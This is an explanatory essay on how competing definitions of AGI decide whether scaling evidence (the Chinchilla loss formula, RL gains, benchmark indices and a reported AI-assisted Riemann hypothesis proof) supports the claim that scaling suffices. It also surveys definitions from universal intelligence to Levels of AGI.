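# What counts as AGI, and how the definition decides which evidence about scaling is relevant

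## What AGI and scaling mean in the claim that scaling is enough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that can only play chess or forecast the weather. Scaling means improving AI by using more computation ("compute"), more data or a larger model. AI companies have done this for most of the past half-decade, and the results have persuaded many researchers that scaling will lead to AGI. Others think that today's systems lack some ingredient that no amount of scaling will supply. The two camps often mean different things by AGI, and nearly as often by scaling, so one side can have good reasons not to be persuaded by a finding that the other takes as proof.

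### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. A system could meet some of these conditions without meeting the others; for example, a machine might run most of a factory while being far less complex than a brain.

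Later use of the term began independently of Gubrud's article. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007. Someone pointed out Gubrud's article to Goertzel only some years later.

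Goertzel had reasons to avoid "strong AI", the nearest existing term. Its opposite, "weak AI", sounds dismissive when applied to a program that beats chess champions, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. He liked that "AGI" echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he was never very happy with the term. He pointed out that no real system is totally general and that nobody quite knows what intelligence is. Legg and a co-author had collected more than seventy definitions of it. So AGI spread as a good book title with no agreed criterion, and people have been proposing criteria ever since.

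### Definitions, operationalisations and benchmarks

A definition of AGI names a property, and an operationalisation makes that property measurable by setting a test and a pass mark. A benchmark is more limited than either. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) describes it as a dataset plus a metric, which a community of researchers takes to represent some task or ability and uses to compare methods.

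Suppose the property is being able to do an accountant's job. A researcher could operationalise it by giving the machine 200 sets of books from real firms and having experienced accountants grade the finished work blind. The books and the grading scheme are the benchmark, and the machine passes if the graders rate its work as highly as a colleague's. Another researcher could keep the benchmark but change the pass mark, or keep the definition but reject the benchmark, arguing that real accountants spend half the day on the phone with clients and the benchmark doesn't test this.

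The psychologist Edwin Boring avoided such quarrels in 1923 by defining intelligence as "what the tests test", a definition quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Under that definition, a high score shows nothing beyond a high score. Most people who define AGI want it to show more, so they need to argue that their test captures the property they named.

### Three ways to spend compute

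Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model and has historically used most of the compute. The model processes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the average loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space. The "log-perplexity" that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports is the same quantity as the loss.

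The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a checking program or some other grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more probable. Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that the method had finally worked for language models and could reach expert human performance "given the right feedback loop". He thought only competitive programming and mathematics had shown this conclusively so far. Pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it does not measure what RL adds.

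Test-time compute is the computation a model uses after training, while it works on a task. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or make several attempts and choose among them, without changing its parameters. RL complements test-time compute by training models to use long chains of reasoning well.

### What the scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law concerns pretraining only. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how large a model to train, and on how much text, for a given amount of compute. As *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later attempt to replicate the work, describes it, they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million parameters to over 16 billion, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. To the resulting losses they fitted this formula:

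L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still suffer, because text is partly unpredictable. It should equal the entropy of natural text.
- A, B, α and β are positive constants, which the researchers estimate from the data. The A term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the B term the penalty for having finite data.

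Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, but neither reaches zero. Because the exponents are fractions, shrinking the penalties takes large increases in N and D. If both exponents were one third, a round number used for illustration, halving the A term would take eight times as many parameters, and halving the B term would take eight times as many tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so halving both penalties would take 64 times the compute.

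The formula also gives the best model size N and amount of data D for a fixed amount of compute C. Minimising L makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). With α and β roughly equal, both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a model twice as large should be trained on twice as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the ratio of 20 is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer to train a small model for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run.

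The formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' own data well. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on larger runs than those used to fit it, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

The scaling law predicts a model's average error in guessing the next token, called the loss. Its equation has no term for a task, an ability or a job. Concluding that scaling will produce AGI therefore requires a further premise that when the loss falls far enough, the property named by some definition of AGI will appear. That premise could be false even if the law held perfectly.

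People often add the premise without noticing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", as quoted in Notes from the Circus. His statement resembles a scaling law, but it substitutes intelligence for the loss that Hoffmann and colleagues measured.

Pachocki argues for the premise openly. On OpenAI's main evaluation set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in writing. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once log-perplexity fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. He also concedes, in a passage that Mint's *Explained* reproduces,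 that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about and that nobody knows the floor, which is E in the formula. These observations are good evidence that a lower loss tends to bring something new, but much weaker evidence that it will bring the particular thing a definition of AGI requires.

### Three claims under one slogan

"Scaling is enough" can mean that larger pretraining runs will be enough to reach AGI, with no other changes to the training recipe. This pretraining claim would fail if the loss kept falling as predicted but the property that defines AGI stopped improving before it reached the required level. It would also fail in practice if developers ran out of useful text before then.

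Recent gains are often poor evidence for it. Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, which draws on many different tests. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
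| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but their index scores differ by more than 15 points. The difference is that o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with a lot of RL to think at length before answering. Anthropic's models show a milder version of this pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the evaluation set-ups behind the index scores differed, so small gaps mean little, though this is less of a concern for a gap of 15 points.

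GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest pretraining effort at the time, beat GPT-4o by ten points, but the table shows larger gains from RL and reasoning, and OpenAI acted accordingly. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models each used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining. It used less than GPT-4.5. Finding a method that needs less compute doesn't refute the claim that scaling pretraining is enough, but gains from that method aren't evidence for the claim.

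A broader claim is that today's methods will suffice with more compute of every kind: bigger pretraining runs, more RL and more thinking at test time. Altman's phrase "train and run" fits this claim. Refuting this all-compute claim would require keeping the methods fixed, increasing all three kinds of compute together and finding that the property stops improving. No company runs that experiment, since each new model comes with new methods as well as more compute. The meaning of "today's methods" also changes over time. In early 2023 the phrase did not include large-scale RL on reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the research group's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Someone who said in 2023 that existing methods were enough cannot simply count that acceleration as evidence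 that they were right.

The most permissive version of the claim is that more compute plus ordinary algorithmic improvement is enough to reach AGI. It would be false if compute and algorithmic efficiency both kept growing at their usual rates and AGI still did not arrive, or if AGI arrived only through a fundamentally new method. If "ordinary" covers every future discovery, the claim predicts only that AI research will eventually succeed, and no evidence could count against it.

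Efficiency estimates suggest a way to distinguish ordinary improvements from new ingredients. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to explain a natural way to calculate them. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. From the scaling curve of last year's methods, it works out that those methods would have needed 10^26 operations to do as well, so the efficiency gain is about threefold. The calculation assumes that the old methods would have matched the new model if given enough compute. Where that is true, the improvement is ordinary in a fairly clear sense, because it does what more compute would have done. If the old curve flattens out below the new result, no multiplier can express the difference, and the advance is a new ingredient.

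The size of these gains is the main reason to keep the three claims separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve 216-fold in three years, and a result that initially took 10^26 operations would take fewer than 5 × 10^23, less than Chinchilla's training run used.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, under a tenth of what the old GPT trend implied for GPT-5. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that this total includes RL. A chart of capabilities rising year by year therefore largely reflects better methods,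 and reading it as the effect of compute alone overstates how much compute contributed.

The same goes for charts of loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation group METR, find that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes how loss responds to N and D when the method stays fixed, but the method changed over those years.

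The effects of compute and algorithms can't be fully separated, either, because some techniques barely help in small training runs but help a lot in large ones. In Davidson's made-up example, one technique is worth a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25, so part of what later looks like a purely algorithmic gain comes from growth in compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better methods. Even so, the recent record supports the compute-plus-algorithms claim far more directly than the other two, because the companies actually used both more compute and better algorithms.

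### Five families of definition

Whether any of the three claims is true depends on how AGI is defined, and the definitions fall into five families.

One family of definitions counts a system as AGI if it performs well on a sufficiently broad range of tests, regardless of how it acquired the ability. Another requires the system to match people in every major mental ability, including memory and perception, so a single serious gap disqualifies it. Economic definitions apply the term to systems that can do most of the work people are paid for. A fourth family is based on how efficiently a system learns skills it has never practised, compared with a person, rather than on what it can already do. The last reserves the term for a system that can build a working model of its world from as little data as a person needs, and the model must be good enough to predict the effects of the system's own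 actions.

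## How a definition decides which evidence counts

The full argument that scaling is enough for AGI has four premises. Let M be something researchers measure, T a pass mark on M, and D the property that a definition of AGI names.

1. The trend premise: M rises with scale.
2. The extrapolation premise: M will go on rising until it reaches T.
3. The linking premise: M validly measures D, so a system that reaches T has D.
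4. The definition premise: having D is what "AGI" means.

If all four premises are true, scaling will produce AGI. Most public argument is about the trend and whether it will last, and people often leave the linking and definition premises unstated.

Suppose M is a model's average score on a set of university exams, T is 90%, and D is competence across academic subjects. We can then test the trend premise by plotting scores against compute. A critic might argue that exam questions had leaked into the training text, or that a new training method produced the gains, as it did between GPT-4o and o1. The extrapolation premise is also empirical, but it concerns models not yet built. A critic of this premise will say that the curve is about to flatten, or that developers will run out of money or text before scores reach 90%. More measurement will eventually show who was right.

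More measurement, such as further exam results, can't settle the definition premise. The objector grants that the model will score 90%, and even that it will be competent across academic subjects, but denies that such competence amounts to AGI. One can reasonably argue for a definition because it fits common usage better or because it picks out the systems that matter for some decision, such as when to regulate.

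The linking premise is partly a matter of definition and partly empirical. People have to agree on D before they can investigate whether M tracks it, for instance by checking whether models with high exam scores also do well when the same material appears in an unfamiliar form.

The choice of D also affects the two empirical premises, because it determines which M is worth plotting. Someone who defines AGI by paid work would rather plot the share of real jobs that a system can complete, and that curve may be flat where the exam curve is steep. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that concepts determine "what counts as evidence". He compares four verdicts on language models, from researchers who saw an early AGI in GPT-4 to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who rated current systems below a house cat. Nguyen thinks the verdicts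 conflict because the speakers had four different things in mind: performance, behaviour, reasoning and efficiency. He thinks the debate would go better with a separate word for each.

In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) objects only to the definition premise. He accepts the scaling record and calls scale "triumphant" at coverage, meaning the range of tasks a system can handle. But he also requires a general system to adapt without human retuning, where he sees partial progress, and to change its own structure to suit a problem, where he sees almost none. A large transformer, the standard architecture of language models, remains a transformer even when given a problem that suits a simple decision tree. Someone who defines AGI by breadth can accept all of this without changing their view, because their definition requires only coverage. Kriuk recognises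 this, describing the rival programmes as "competing hypotheses about what the destination is".

### Relevance as a likelihood ratio

Evidence supports a claim when the evidence is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, you multiply your prior odds for the claim by this ratio to get your updated odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, and the evidence is irrelevant to the claim, however impressive it is.

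The following numbers are invented. A person gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that scaling suffices for AGI, and then learns that larger models have kept improving on exams. Under a breadth definition, she thinks this result had a probability of 0.8 if scaling suffices. If scaling doesn't suffice, she would have expected scores to stall in some subjects, so she gives the result only 0.4. Her new belief is:

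(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

Under an efficient-learning definition, the probability of the result if scaling suffices is again 0.8. But a slow learner can also pass more exams by working through more text, so the result was quite likely anyway. She puts it at 0.7 if scaling does not suffice:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53

The same numbers imply what she should think after a run of good results, or after a disappointing one:

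| Definition | After one improvement | After five independent improvements | After one stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Efficient learning | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Two people who start from the same belief, see the same five results and reason correctly can therefore end up at 0.97 and 0.66. In practice the gap would be smaller, because exam results are far from independent. A model that improves at law usually improves at medicine too, so five exam results carry less information than five independent ones would. The two people would also probably not start at the same 0.5, since "scaling suffices for breadth" and "scaling suffices for efficient learning" are different claims.

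The last column matters as much as the others. If exam scores stalled, the person who defines AGI by breadth would have to revise their view a lot, and the other person much less. Anyone who dismisses good exam results as irrelevant to their definition has to treat bad ones the same way.

### A hard case: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, and it has deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had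 compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it.

Alpöge and Claude both did substantial work. In the letter that thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes, Alpöge says he steered the work towards two ideas he wanted to combine, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find the proof.

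Hardly anyone expected the proof in 2026; a week earlier, forecasters had put the date at about 2035. But a surprising result can still be weak evidence about whether scaling suffices. Its strength as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which in turn depends on the definition of AGI. If the proof had a probability of 0.02 given that scaling suffices and 0.01 given that it doesn't (invented numbers again), the ratio is 2, the same as in the breadth example, where the exam results were unsurprising.

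Under a breadth definition, the proof is modest evidence because it shows extraordinary depth in only one field. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, likens it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. The comparison understates how general Claude is, since Deep Blue could only play chess. But people knew about Claude's range before the proof, so the proof adds little to the case for it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes seriously the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Testing whether a model can plan a wedding would provide more evidence about its breadth than having it prove another theorem.

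The result's relevance to paid work depends on how far the methods carry over. Marcus points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it, and a computer can rarely check their results. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who observes that solving the problem doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or get a corporate tax return right. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a more alarming conclusion, which thezvi also quotes, that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research.

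Both men expect the methods to work best where results can be checked, but they disagree about how much important work has checkable results. The proof provides no evidence on that question, whereas a survey of occupations would.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, explicitly treats success in mathematics as evidence of ability in other fields. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argues that AI surpassed the raw cognitive demands of everyday engineering and business in late 2024, when it aced a mathematics competition called the AIME, and that it has now surpassed those of nearly every major field. He says AI still lacked domain knowledge, context and know-how, but not raw intelligence. Under an economic definition, this is a large concession, because employers pay for those things as well as for intelligence,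 and a system without them can't do the job. If Wang is right about 2024, AI can excel at mathematics years before it can do the work that this ability is supposed to make possible.

If AGI is defined by the ability to learn from little data, the proof is almost irrelevant. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and Musk's company has billions of hours of training data. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That is a fair point, but the proof doesn't help to settle how to count a teenager's experience.

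Claude's proof was new, which counts against the idea that language models only repeat what they have read. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in March that a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or an unforeseen connection between existing areas. But an efficient-learning definition is about how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill, and a slow learner with a vast amount of experience can also produce something new.

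A single proof also doesn't establish a trend under any definition. Understanding AI lists a series of results that looks more like one: an Erdős conjecture in May, the Navier–Stokes problem in September, 706 significant results from OpenAI in October, and then the Riemann hypothesis. The series shows fast progress but doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, so it supports the compute-plus-algorithms claim at most.

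### Construct validity, and switching definitions

Wang's step from mathematics to business raises the problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Exams work tolerably well for people because human abilities are correlated. A student who can answer hard questions about contract law has usually also read cases, argued about them and learned to explain them, so the examiner can test one ability and infer the others. The inference is riskier with a model, which may have acquired only the ability that the exam tests. Nguyen notes that language models can solve research-level mathematics problems and still rank 9.11 as greater than 9.9, which would be bizarre for a human mathematician.

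*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) distinguishes between consistent scoring and measurement invariance in well-established human tests. After a century of work on test construction, different examiners who follow the same procedure will get similar scores. Measurement invariance is psychologists' term for a further requirement, that the questions measure the same property in a machine as in a person and that equal scores mean equal ability. Consistent scoring doesn't guarantee measurement invariance, which can fail for ordinary reasons, such as the machine having a search tool or a better prompt.

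Validity also depends on what is being measured. A bar exam might be a good test of legal knowledge, a mediocre test of whether someone can run a law practice, and a very poor test of how quickly they would learn another country's legal system. So when someone says a benchmark is valid, it makes sense to ask which property it is supposed to measure.

If people don't say which definition of AGI they are using, they can easily prove a claim under one definition and assert it under another. Aguilera Briones gives an example, constructed from common arguments of 2023 to 2025, in which current systems count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from a selection of tasks may be enough under a definition based on task performance. But "a well-educated adult" is also the standard in a much stricter definition, which requires a system to match such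 a person across the whole range of mental abilities. The models in the 2025 study he cites failed that test, with a severe weakness in storing long-term memories. The argument supports its conclusion only under the lenient definition, but the conclusion sounds more impressive because readers associate it with the strict one.

Sceptics can make the same switch in reverse. If a system needs far more practice than a person to learn an unfamiliar game, that is good evidence that it isn't AGI under a definition based on efficient learning. It is much weaker evidence that the system can't do most office work, because developers can often supply the practice for that work in advance.

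Some switches are harder to spot because the definition doesn't cover the point in dispute. Marcus argues that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a human mathematician to guide the proof. This is right if AGI has to work without expert guidance, but many definitions leave that unspecified.

### Two attempts to put the definition first

Aguilera Briones proposes to examine definitions before using them to judge systems, which he calls definitional alignment. He asks five questions of each definition:

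- Could competent judges agree on whether a system had passed?
- Does it require breadth across fields fixed in advance?
- Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify the standard of comparison, for instance the average adult or an expert?
- Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it.

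The performance definition, which most readily supports the claim that AGI has arrived, scored low on four of the five questions. The definitions based on human mental abilities and on efficient learning each scored high on three. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them all himself, and he acknowledges that no independent raters have tried the scheme. He also designed the questions to reward precision, so a definition that scores low is hard to apply in public but may still name the property that matters most. His more important claim is that further capability results can't settle the dispute alone, because the definitions describe different quantities rather than offering rival estimates of one.

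Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a similar case mathematically. He argues that "system A is AGI" is an incomplete statement, like "A is to the left". To complete it, one has to specify a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ that says how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as compute and time. One of his nine conditions for AGI, breadth, then reads:

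P(score on a task drawn from μ ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the score that counts as competent, and δ is the share of tasks a system can fail and still meet the definition. If δ = 0.05, the system must be competent on at least 95% of the tasks it encounters.

His central theorem is that a system can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof takes a task the system does well and a task it does badly, and considers two distributions, each containing only one of them. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the verdict depends on the distribution in extreme cases. It leaves open whether any two reasonable distributions would give different verdicts.

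A second theorem concerns small changes to the mix of tasks. Majumdar overstates this result when he says that arbitrarily small changes can destroy the property. If δ is 0.05 and a system fails 1% of tasks, replacing a share η of the mix with a task it always fails raises the failure rate to 0.01 × (1 − η) + η, which passes 5% only once η exceeds about 4%. A system that barely qualifies can lose the property after a tiny change, but one that qualifies comfortably can keep it through a change about as large as its margin.

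Majumdar concludes that predictions of general intelligence from scaling trends are "not even well-formed propositions" without a definition of "general", and that giving a date for AGI without specifying the task distribution and how performance will be judged is a category error. This seems too strong, because "healthy" has no exact definition either, and people still make true and useful statements about who is healthy. A vague claim can be clearly true or false in easy cases. Only disputed cases, which include current systems, need the missing details.

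### Whether good definitions would converge

Another of Majumdar's results suggests how the disagreement might shrink. He proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average score a system can get under any weighting of the tasks equals its score on its worst task. A system that does well on every task will therefore pass under any weighting, and the choice of weights matters less as the worst scores rise.

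One view is that good definitions would all pick out the same systems in the end, so the choice among them affects only when AGI is said to arrive. A machine that matched people in every mental ability, including learning, would presumably also pass any reasonable set of tests and do most desk work. Ability in one area might also lead to ability in others. Wang and Yudkowsky both expect models this good at mathematics to become good at improving AI, and a system that can do AI research might help to build a successor with whatever abilities it lacks.

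The inference from doing most paid work to learning as quickly as people do is weaker than the reverse inference. A system could do most paid work because its developers had trained it on enormous amounts of data for each occupation, even if it learned much more slowly than any of the people it replaced. If occupations changed slowly enough, it could keep doing that work indefinitely without learning any faster.

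Even if one system met both definitions, that would not settle the argument about scaling. Suppose larger models built with today's methods learn to do most paid work, and one of them then discovers a fundamentally new method that lets its successor learn as efficiently as a person. The successor meets both definitions. Scaling was enough to reach AGI in the economic sense, but reaching it in the efficient-learning sense also required the new method.

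## AGI as good performance on a broad range of tests

Under a breadth definition, a system is AGI if it performs well enough on a large enough share of a wide range of tasks, however much data or computation it needed to learn them. Majumdar's breadth condition defines this exactly, given a choice of tasks and weights, a score that counts as competent, and a share of tasks that the system may fail.

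Scaling results are more directly relevant to this definition than to any other, because a benchmark score already measures performance on tasks. However, the tasks that researchers have turned into benchmarks may not be representative of other tasks.

### Universal intelligence

The most general definition of this kind covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many environments, and turned it into a formula:

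Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.
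- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for every extra bit of program length, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about a billionth. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. An agent that follows this principle will, on average, do well under these weights.

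The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores almost zero, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine can't do anything else. A crude program that records which actions brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find K(μ), you would have to run every program shorter than the best one found so far and check whether it describes the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so you can keep finding shorter programs without ever being sure that you have the shortest.

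Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by generating random environments and testing the agent in each. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means a calculation can get ever closer to the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

Complexity also depends on the programming language. If translating between two languages takes a 20-bit program, switching languages can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about a million, and this can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents but concede that they have no elegant solution.

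*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Weighting environments by simplicity has the odd consequence that performance in complex ones hardly affects an agent's score. If the shortest description of a hospital ward took only 1,000 bits, the ward's weight would be about 10^−301. A defender can reply that an agent able to work out thousands of unfamiliar simple environments has an ability that would also help in the hospital. That is plausible but is a further empirical claim.

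Υ also has no pass mark. Legg and Hutter don't know what a person would score, which makes it hard to use human level, the obvious choice. They suspect a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

### Levels of AGI

Sixteen years later, Legg helped to write a definition with human pass marks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rate systems by performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they do that well. The result is a grid with a narrow and a general column. Apart from a bottom row for software without AI, it looks like this:

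| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
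| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

"Skilled" means that a model's English prose is compared only with prose by people who are fluent and literate in English. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people have meant by AGI. Their examples mostly date from 2023, and the September 2025 revision still lists no general system above Emerging.

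"Levels of AGI" deliberately sets no benchmark and leaves open which tasks to include and how many a system must pass. A rating requires meeting the standard on "most" cognitive tasks, but the paper predicts that the eventual share will be very high, though probably below 100%. It also says that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. A model that matched the median skilled adult on 85% of tasks would therefore qualify if "most" means a majority, but not if failing a few ordinary tasks is enough to disqualify it.

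*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, finds that the field still lacks an empirical basis for measuring progress, and proposes organising tests around human mental abilities.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, separate breadth from depth more sharply. Above a zero for systems that can't do anything, their generality scale has five steps:

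- G.1: one task, such as a single game.
- G.2: a group of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: several domains that draw on different mental abilities.
- G.4: most domains of human cognitive work.
- G.5: all of them.

They put AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and both GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more capable than GPT-3.5, and they rate it higher for the complexity of the goals it can pursue, but not for breadth. Someone who defines AGI as G.4 would therefore have seen no progress between these two models, even though benchmark scores rose a great deal.

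### What exams and indices add

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to test breadth and depth together. Specialists in dozens of subjects wrote about 2,500 questions with short, definite answers. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) describes one question that requires translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another about how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports.

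The best model in early 2025 scored 8%. A year later, Gemini 3 had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which gives a score of about 90% for human experts in their own fields. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

These figures exaggerate the improvement somewhat. The exam's makers had removed questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. Claude Fable 5.2 also had tools, unlike the 2025 models. But neither comes close to explaining a rise from 8% to 74% in under two years.

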